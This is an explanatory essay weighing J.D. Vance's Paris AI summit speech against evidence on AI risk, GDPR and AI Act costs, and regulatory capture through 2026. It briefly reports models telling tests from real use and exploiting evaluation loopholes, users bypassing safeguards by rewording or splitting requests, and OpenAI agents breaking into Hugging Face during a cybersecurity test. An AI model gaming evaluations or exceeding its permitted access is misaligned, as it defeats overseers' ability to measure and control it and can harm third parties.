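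This evidence makes it hard to defend Vance's silence about such risks, but it does not refute his claim about regulation. The experts did not assess AI's benefits, recommend policies or discuss how regulation might affect the speed of development. A delegate could accept every finding in the report and still believe a particular law would do more harm than good.

### Do safety and opportunity conflict?

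In his reply to the *Financial Times*, Russell rejected the choice Vance offered between safety and a successful AI industry. If AI has to be safe before people will rely on it, work on safety is part of building that industry. Shortly before France hosted Vance, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, had made the same argument in their joint foreword to Bengio's report. They wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety", because safety brings trust.

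Vance's defenders could point to his caveat that not all safety concerns "go out the window". *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), from the conservative news site RedState, quotes the caveat along with his next point, that governments must focus now on the chance "to catch lightning in a bottle". Read this way, he was ranking priorities, on the grounds that attention is limited and the opportunity may not last. Richards also defended a milder position than Vance's hand-wringing line suggests, since he objected only to treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Vance's opening and similarly argues that AI is not inherently unsafe and that "responsible AI" is a better term than "AI safety".

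Vance did include the caveat, but he named no safety concern that he wanted to keep and nobody who should deal with it, so a government following his advice would not know what to retain. Chappaz and Kyle's argument is also incomplete. Trust can increase adoption in general while a particular test or reporting duty delays a particular product, and a company that pays for the test may get little of the benefit if the public comes to trust the whole industry. Whether safety and opportunity conflict therefore depends on the rule and how much expense and delay it causes, and neither the foreword nor the speech compared actual rules.

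### Were safeguards keeping up?

Many critics thought the real problem was how fast AI was improving. Peter Wildeford said this pace left no time to waste. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, compared the summit to "policymakers on horseback, struggling to install seatbelts on a passing Lamborghini". Bengio's report partly supports this view. Developers were using about four times as much computing power each year to train the leading models, while methods for explaining why a model gave a particular answer remained severely limited. But its experts disagreed about whether progress in the coming months and years would be slow or extremely rapid.

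Defenders of the speech could also reasonably cite the International AI Safety Report, which describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while governments that wait may be unprepared or act too late. The Chamber's preference for existing law fits the concern about acting early, and Miles's point about survivable failures fits the concern about waiting.

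MacCarthy considered existential risk a distraction but still wanted strong safeguards, because he thought advanced models created serious new risks, including weapons made by non-experts and unprecedented cyberattacks. He wanted government testing to continue, and cited the American and British institutes' joint assessments of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples. On this view, Vance was right to drop the apocalyptic tone but should have offered a plan for testing.

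A year later, the critics had more evidence on their side. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies had released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. These findings are based on research from before December 2025, and AI agents have since become able to complete far longer tasks.

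The new edition also reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. Improved safeguards made harmful answers harder to obtain, although users could still sometimes get them by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, most of them without being legally required to.

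Not all of the new findings favoured the critics. Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control. They also found no effect of AI on overall employment, which so far gives little support to Hoffman's forecast that many millions would be displaced. But they did see signs that demand for early-career workers was falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, which casts some doubt on Vance's promise that AI would never replace human beings.

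### Would other governments drop the subject?

Critics also feared the speech's effect abroad. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that any hope of consensus had disappeared by the second day, when Vance spoke. Mowshowitz thought hopes of international cooperation on existential risk were "utterly collapsing". Foreign governments had reason to take the speech seriously as a statement of policy. Soliman (2025) interpreted it as one within three days, in *JD Vance Unveils America's AI Doctrine*.

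Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy institute, cites this as a sign that the shift "reverberated beyond Paris", and Richards welcomed it as proof that other nations were reframing the debate. But Britain is unlikely to have planned the change in only a few days, so the speech probably didn't cause it. The renamed institute also kept much of its old work. In the announcement that MacCarthy quotes, the government said the institute would study how criminals and others could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

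Defenders of the speech could reply that a government can drop the word "safety" and still work on the subject, and the British case supports them. By 2025 the word covered a great deal. R Street Institute objected to European rules that limit speech, and to Biden-era documents that described algorithms as biased and a threat to Americans' rights. Bengio's report partly confirms this breadth, since it discusses bias, copyright and the environment alongside biological weapons. It also counts answers slanted against certain opinions as an established harm, and Vance made the same complaint about image generators.

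Still, this reply justifies only a narrower definition of safety. R Street had also criticised the earlier summits, which concentrated on catastrophic risk, as too gloomy about AI. Believing that officials have stretched "safety" to cover political opinions is no reason to worry less about pathogens. Vance could have made this distinction in a sentence, much as Britain did when it renamed its institute. Not everyone who disliked the Bletchley agenda wanted fewer risks covered, since MacCarthy wanted to keep bias testing as well.

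Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. They left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. This removed much of what American conservatives had objected to. Even so, the new edition's list of countries on the advisory panel includes China, India, France and Britain but not the United States, which had a nominee in 2025.

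Other governments continued to discuss AI's risks. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the new panel's first report was available to them. But Russell remained dissatisfied with the results. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused technology companies of running an "arms race". Fortune (2026) reports that he still thought unregulated development could, at worst, end in human extinction.

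## Does regulation hold AI back in the way Vance claimed?

Vance's case against regulation contains four claims that evidence could in principle test:

- Rules burden small firms most.
- Some firms block users in the EU to avoid the rules.
- Open regulation explains America's lead in AI.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Research on the GDPR largely supports him on small firms, and some companies did shut out European users. There is much less evidence that light regulation produced the American lead. None of the research below shows that regulation could stop AI development altogether, and the AI laws that have taken effect since the speech are too mild to show whether it could.

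Most of the research covers the GDPR because it has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure its effects. They can't simply compare Europe before and after that date, since investment, app stores and cloud computing were also changing for other reasons.

### Investment in young companies

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared how the number of venture investment deals changed in the EU and in the United States over the same period, and attributed the difference to the law. For example, if deals had grown by 5% in the United States and fallen by 20% in the EU, the estimated effect would be a drop of 25 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally and anything about the EU that stayed the same. It assumes that investment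 in the two places would have moved in parallel without the law.

The data run from January 2014 to April 2019. The monthly number of deals for EU ventures fell by an average of 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The fall was about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data, and larger for companies selling to consumers than for those selling to businesses. A general European slump would probably not have followed this pattern, so the GDPR is a likely cause.

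The study also partly supports Vance's point about small firms, since deals for ventures up to three years old fell by 30.3%. But it covers less than a year under the law, and the effect was strongest in the first six months. Jia suggested that some investors held back because they did not know what regulators would accept. That kind of decline could fade as regulators' expectations become clearer.

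Some of the missing investors were American. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) added a third comparison, between industries more and less exposed to data rules. In the more exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone, so European start-ups may have lost both money and experienced investors who judge and organise deals.

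### Apps on Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total, so the missing apps apparently included future successes. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a law that raises costs would mostly remove apps that few people would have used. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by 32% in the long run. This estimate leaves out the full value of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive after the law, although this partly continued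 an earlier trend.

The design is weaker than that of the investment study. The GDPR also binds developers outside the EU, so Janßen and colleagues had almost no unaffected group to compare with and relied mainly on timing. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

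Oxford's Human Centred Computing group (2022) replied that Google had probably removed most of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then began the first large removal of apps in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in March 2018, before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, similar to its earlier losses.

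This objection seriously weakens the claim about apps leaving, but it matters less for the claim about new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the arrival of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store, which a clear-out at Google cannot explain. But arrivals had started falling on both stores before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers planning ahead for the law, though a maturing market would produce much the same decline. The GDPR probably did discourage some new apps, but half is best treated as an upper limit on its effect.

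### The cost to an ordinary firm

A law can change what firms do with data without costing most of them much. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares domestic firms in the EU with similar American firms in the same industries, using a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of firms between 2015 and 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 25.7% less data than the American ones and used 15.4% less computation.

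From these changes, they estimated that the law had raised the effective cost of data by 22.4% on average, and by 28.1% for software firms. This cost includes the work of protecting data and the risk of penalties. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, total variable costs rose by only 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across all EU firms in those industries, that still comes to €18.1 billion a year.

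Larger firms had smaller increases in the cost of data, as Vance would have predicted. The low average cost is also consistent with the fall in investment, because a start-up built entirely on personal data may face higher costs than the average firm. Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals and did not measure effects on innovation or the benefits of privacy, so the low cost they found does not rule out a larger loss of new products.

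### Blocked users and delayed products

Vance was right that some firms had blocked European users. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* did so when the GDPR took effect. But both papers belonged to a large publisher, so they are poor examples of struggling small firms. The publisher may have earned too little from European readers to make compliance worthwhile.

With AI products, delay may be the more common problem. The German internet industry association eco points out that Booking.com, a Dutch company, offered its AI Trip Planner in the United States about 18 months before offering it in the EU. Companies have other reasons to start in a large English-speaking market, so we cannot tell from the gap how much of the delay was due to regulation. Companies also have an interest in blaming rules they dislike.

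Even where European law did cause a delay, the AI Act may not have been responsible. *The EU AI Act*, an opinion piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the late launches people blamed on the AI Act were really due to the Digital Services Act, and that the GDPR's reputation had affected how people saw the AI Act. If so, Vance criticized the relevant laws when he complained about the Digital Services Act and the GDPR but not the AI Act.

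### From privacy law to AI law

The GDPR findings apply best to AI where the mechanism is the same. Vague duties and several regulators can make investors nervous in either case. Compliance also has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, excluding the cost of checking that the system complied. But a study for the Commission put the cost of building a quality-management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. A large manufacturer may already have such a system, while a start-up probably does not. These were forecasts for a draft law, and actual costs may be quite different.

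In other respects the GDPR is a poor guide. It applies to nearly everyone who handles personal data, while lawmakers can aim AI rules at a few large developers, as the EU did with its extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. Frontier developers also spend heavily on computation, and Demirer and colleagues found smaller cost increases at firms that use computation more intensively. On the other hand, a regulator might forbid a developer that trains on text from all over the internet to use some of that data at all, and a 22% rise in the cost of data does not capture that risk.

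There is a little direct evidence on the AI Act. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) tracked regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture funding for AI-enabled medical devices over six years, before and after the Act was announced. It found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that one dataset, from the OECD, showed a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries.

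This counts against predictions that the Act would immediately drive products out of Europe. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the Act's duties, since an announcement costs firms nothing directly. Medical devices are also an unusual case because their makers are used to regulators. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth explains in *The Impact of the EU AI Act on the Development and Use* that AI devices can count as high-risk because they already fall under EU medical device law. Start-ups in a less regulated field might react more strongly.

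### What explains America's lead?

These studies cannot show why America leads, because they measure changes after 2018, when it was already ahead. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all founded more than a decade before the GDPR took effect. But Europe had adopted an earlier privacy directive in 1995, so the timing does not entirely rule out regulation as a cause.

The best-known case against Vance's explanation appeared before he spoke. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the gap is large. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73%. American companies also invest six times as much in AI as European ones do. But Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes this mainly to four other things:

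- **Fragmented markets.** The EU's digital single market is incomplete, so a company that succeeds in one country cannot easily expand to the others.
- **Capital.** Europe's capital markets are underdeveloped, which limits how far technology companies can grow there.
- **Bankruptcy law.** European laws punish failure more harshly and so discourage people from taking risks.
- **Talent.** The EU has no active immigration policy for attracting skilled people from abroad, while American companies have drawn on foreign talent for decades.

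These causes are plausible, and they make it hard to credit the whole American lead to "an open regulatory environment", as Vance did. China also complicates his claim, because DeepSeek built R1 under the kind of authoritarian government he criticised. But Bradford offers an explanation without measuring how much each cause contributes. Nobody could work that out exactly by comparing only two economies that differ in dozens of ways.

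*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further than the evidence allows when it draws on Bradford's work to argue that the trade-off between innovation and regulation is largely an illusion. The fall of a quarter in venture deals was real, even if it was temporary. Bradford's argument is compatible with the investment study, because difference-in-differences cancels out the lasting differences she describes. Europe could have had weak technology investment for decades because of its capital markets, and then lost more because of the GDPR.

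### The Draghi report

Vance's supporters can also cite Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who completed a report on EU competitiveness for the European Commission in 2024. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) quotes his warning that an "excessive regulatory and administrative burden" can make EU companies less competitive, which is close to Vance's wording. Legal Dive reports that Draghi also counted about 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. According to a passage quoted in Lawfare, more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms called regulatory obstacles and paperwork their greatest challenge.

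Draghi supports Vance's remark about firms avoiding Europe. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, cites his warning that young innovative companies may choose not to operate in the EU at all, while larger firms, often from outside the EU, can absorb the costs. EPICENTER adds that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) founded in the EU have moved abroad, mostly to the United States. The count does not show why they left, and companies looking for investors or a bigger market would also have gone to the United States.

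Yet Draghi and Vance wanted different things. Lawfare notes that Draghi did not directly oppose digital regulation. He complained mainly that rules overlap and that each country applies them differently, which is also part of what Bradford means by a fragmented market. One clear European rule in place of 27 versions would resolve much of this complaint, though Vance might still call it excessive. Draghi also wanted investment in connectivity, computing infrastructure and electronics.

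Draghi was more critical a year later. Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change?* summarises a September 2025 speech in which he said that the GDPR alone made data 20% more expensive for EU firms than for American ones. He also joined more than 40 European chief executives in asking the EU to pause its rules for high-risk AI until it understood their drawbacks. The 20% figure is close to the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, but it is easily misunderstood on its own, because they also found that more expensive data raised most firms' total costs by well under 1%.

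Even some free-market economists doubt that loosening digital laws would do much by itself. *Why GDPR Reform Isn't Enough*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, argues that reforming the GDPR and the AI Act misses the bigger problem of barriers within the single market, especially in services. This view is much closer to Bradford's than to Vance's.

### The $700 billion forecast

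The most likely source for Vance's figure of $700 billion of AI spending in 2028, over half of it American, is IDC, a market research company. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) put the American share at $336 billion, or 53%. Two months later, IDC (2024) forecast more than $749 billion by 2028 for technologies that support AI. The midpoint of the two totals is about $690 billion, which is consistent with Vance's $700 billion, "give or take".

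If IDC was his source, the number is weaker evidence of America's "unparalleled" investment in research and development than Vance suggested. The August forecast covers what customers spend on AI software, hardware and services, with banks and other financial firms accounting for more than a fifth of the total, so it is better evidence of where organisations buy AI than of where it is invented. IDC also made the forecast while Biden's AI order was still in force, so the expected American majority did not depend on the deregulation Vance was promising.

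Vance's figure of $700 billion for worldwide AI spending was much too low as a prediction. *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that IDC expected $334 billion of spending in 2025 on infrastructure alone, meaning the computing equipment that AI runs on. The United States accounted for 77% of such spending in the last quarter of that year (IDC, 2026). *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026*, BriefGlance's summary of a report from the American lender CoBank, reports that America's largest cloud companies spent an estimated $400 billion on AI-related investment in 2025 and expected to spend $700 billion in 2026. These companies alone would therefore reach Vance's worldwide total two years early.

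Other estimates for 2026 are higher. The research firm TS Lombard expected $800 billion of global spending on AI and data centres, with more than 80% of it in the United States (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). Gartner, a competitor of IDC, forecast $2.59 trillion (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees AI spending hit USD $2.59 trillion in 2026*). The forecasters clearly count different things, since Gartner's figure for AI infrastructure in 2025 was $975.6 billion, almost three times IDC's. None of these totals can be compared exactly with the one Vance gave, but AI spending grew very fast on every measure, and the American share was well over half wherever there is a national breakdown.

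Vance was right about where the money would go. The investment boom does not prove his claim about regulation, because money also goes where the leading companies, their chips and their investors already are.

### AI rules since the speech

New AI laws have provided a partial test of Vance's claim. EU rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test their models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules until August 2026.

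California's governor signed a law known as SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. All covered developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

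New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its duties were not due to start until January 2027, so there is little evidence so far of whether it holds AI back. The Trump administration has also been trying to override state AI laws.

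These laws partly address Vance's complaint, since they largely spare the small firms he was worried about. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53. The laws also require much that leading developers had already promised at the Seoul summit, such as publishing a safety framework, so the extra cost should be modest.

Under the new rules, AI spending kept rising and developers kept releasing more capable models. This is good evidence that transparency duties of this kind do not cripple frontier AI, though it does not rule out smaller harm. With spending growing by nearly half in a year, as Gartner forecast for 2026, a loss of a few per cent would be impossible to detect.

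There is also no good comparison group. The leading American developers sell in both Europe and California, so they are all subject to the same rules. Janßen and colleagues had this difficulty with apps, but they had millions of them to count. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and each one's release dates also depend on chips, money, competitors and whether its latest training run worked. Nobody outside a company can tell whether a reporting duty delayed a model's release by, say, a month.

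The same problem makes it almost impossible to test whether regulation could kill the industry. A strict enough law certainly could, since a government could ban the training of large models, but it is more useful to ask how much harm particular rules do short of a ban. In the first year of the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, European ventures made roughly three-quarters of the deals that the comparison with the United States would have predicted. The law seems to have done real damage to young firms, but it came nowhere near killing the industry.

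## Do dominant AI companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves?

In Paris, Vance suspected that dominant companies would use safety rules against small firms, but newer American laws largely exempt those firms. Some dominant companies did ask for strict rules in 2023, but most of the largest ones opposed the bills that legislators later wrote. Anthropic was the main exception. When its chief executive called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, Vance repeated his suspicion, then partly withdrew it within two days.

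### How a rule can shut out rivals

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the American economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. When a rule raises profits, a handful of companies gain a lot and organise to get it, while few customers fight it because each loses only a little. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new competitors.

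A licence for powerful AI models could protect a dominant company in several steps. A leading developer warns lawmakers about a danger and offers to explain the technology. The lawmakers know less than the developer, so they copy its existing safety practices into the law. The developer already has the required staff, tests and paperwork, while a newcomer has to pay for them before it has much revenue. The newcomer must also keep paying its engineers while it waits for approval. Some newcomers run out of money, others never start, and the customers they would have won stay with the leading developer. If a rule required tests but no approval, newcomers would avoid the wait but still have to pay for the tests.

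A large company can profit from a rule it has to obey if the rule drives smaller competitors out of business and the company takes over their sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs every company $2 million a year, whatever its size, and that every company has a profit margin of 8% before that cost. The annual profit of a company with $10 billion in sales falls from $800 million to $798 million, while a start-up with $20 million in sales goes from a profit of $1.6 million to a loss of $400,000. If two such start-ups close and the large company takes over their $40 million of sales, it earns another $3.2 million a year, which more than covers its compliance costs.

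If the law instead covers only companies with sales above $500 million, both start-ups survive and the large company loses $2 million. Which companies a proposed rule covers is therefore better evidence of protectionism than who asked for it. A rule that exempts small companies can still protect an incumbent, though, because a rival just above the threshold has to pay, and that may be the rival the incumbent fears most.

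### From "little tech" to Paris

Vance had been a venture capitalist before he entered the Senate, and venture investors were already making this argument about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. Andreessen accepted that some people sincerely feared AI, but he described executives as bootleggers if they would profit from regulation that gave them a cartel, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

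On 5 July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Six days later Vance, then a senator from Ohio, spoke at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI. He said the heads of larger technology companies, which already had an advantage in AI, very often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He worried that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", the result would help them rather than the American consumer.

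His warning in Paris seven months later was almost the same. Given the timing, Vance probably knew the investors' case, though he could have reached the same view from his own years in the business. The investors also had an interest in light regulation, which benefits people who invest in fast-growing companies. Andreessen Horowitz had put money into AI developers, including Mistral and Musk's xAI. By Vance's own test, lawmakers should also ask who benefits when someone requests that there be no rule.

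### What the companies asked for, and what they fought

The best evidence for Vance's suspicion is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Altman said he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also said he did not want to hold back smaller start-ups or open-source developers. A week later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders proposed letting companies build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. That would have exempted most start-ups, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI.

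OpenAI was less keen on the rules that the EU was writing. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that it had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. By May 2025 Altman had also changed his mind about US rules, telling senators that requiring approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the country's lead. OpenAI was much larger by then and could have afforded a licence more easily, so if it had wanted licensing mainly to keep rivals out, it should have wanted it more in 2025 than in 2023. But other things had changed too, including competition from DeepSeek and an administration that disliked licensing.

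California's SB 1047 was a clearer test, because companies had to take a position on a specific text. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in certain kinds of disaster. The bill covered a new model only if training it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, far beyond the reach of any ordinary start-up.

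| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | State AI laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for federal relief from state laws |
| Google | Opposed it | Asked for pre-emption of state laws on frontier models |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it | Opposed the ten-year ban and endorsed SB 53 |

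OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta feared that legal liability would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. Anthropic at first objected to parts of the bill, including a new state agency and penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm. Wiener removed or softened much of what Anthropic had objected to. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to the bill, supported it.

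Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed SB 1047, although it exempted nearly every company they were speaking for. They argued, reasonably, that many start-ups build on open-weight models from larger developers. If Meta stopped releasing its models because it might be liable for what others did with them, even exempt start-ups would lose a free input. But this is a different mechanism from regulatory capture, since Meta, the incumbent in this case, opposed the bill.

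Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The exemption for cheaper models had answered Vance's objection that safety rules protect dominant companies. A law that satisfied Newsom might have cost small firms more.

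In 2025 the largest companies put more effort into pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. OpenAI and Google both asked for it when the White House invited comments on its action plan that March. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that such a ban was "too blunt an instrument", and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In August Andreessen Horowitz, which champions "little tech", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of a political fund of more than $100 million that opposed strict AI rules.

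Companies may also gain from asking for regulation in general while resisting particular bills, because they look responsible and lawmakers invite them to help write the details. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasised some goals. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they identified agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. The interviews are informed opinion and don't measure how often capture happens, but they suggest that Vance described only one kind of capture and that an incumbent can also capture policy by preventing new rules.

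Anthropic fits Vance's description better than its larger rivals do, since it has asked for binding rules and endorsed actual legislation. In October 2025 David Sacks accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei pointed out that month that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempts smaller developers from its main duties. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but the law could still give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers, because a company that already tests its models and publishes the results has less to change than one that doesn't.

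### Amodei's call to slow down

The argument returned in September 2026, after a summer in which many people in the industry had become alarmed. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The same month, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

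In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

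He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

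Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals. He did not propose to stop training models. He said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

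Altman backed Amodei's call the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its own work, and that it had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. The heads of Google's AI division and Microsoft also endorsed the call.

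### The administration's answer

Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied on Sunday 13 September. He wrote that the companies were the frontier, so if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the research organisation that Amodei had suggested as an evaluator.

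That day, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, similarly said the labs did not need Congress to slow themselves down, though he also wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to meet as soon as possible. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's allies, including venture capitalists, saw the warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to lock in favourable rules.

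Vance joined in on Monday, telling reporters he felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". He named no company and did not explain the comparison, as IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes. He also said that AI had risks, that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules. In Paris he had told governments to ask who benefits from a proposed rule, and on Monday he hinted, without giving evidence, that the companies asking for regulation do.

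Vance then made a different argument on the All-In Podcast, which Sacks hosts with three other technology investors. He asked why people at the frontier were saying "we've built Frankenstein" and proposing "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, and if it was too late for that, they should build defences. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) also quotes a complaint that Anthropic's newest models included a powerful hacking tool that companies desperate to defend themselves could not access.

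In the same interview, Vance largely dropped the accusation of bad faith, at least against Amodei. He said everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was "very earnest" and that his position was "not about regulatory capture". Vance still objected to the proposal itself, but he overstated it. Amodei had asked for coordination among democracies and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states, which is far less than a single world authority. Vance's complaint about access was more practical, but companies have reasons to be careful about who gets a model that finds security flaws, because attackers can use it as well as defenders.

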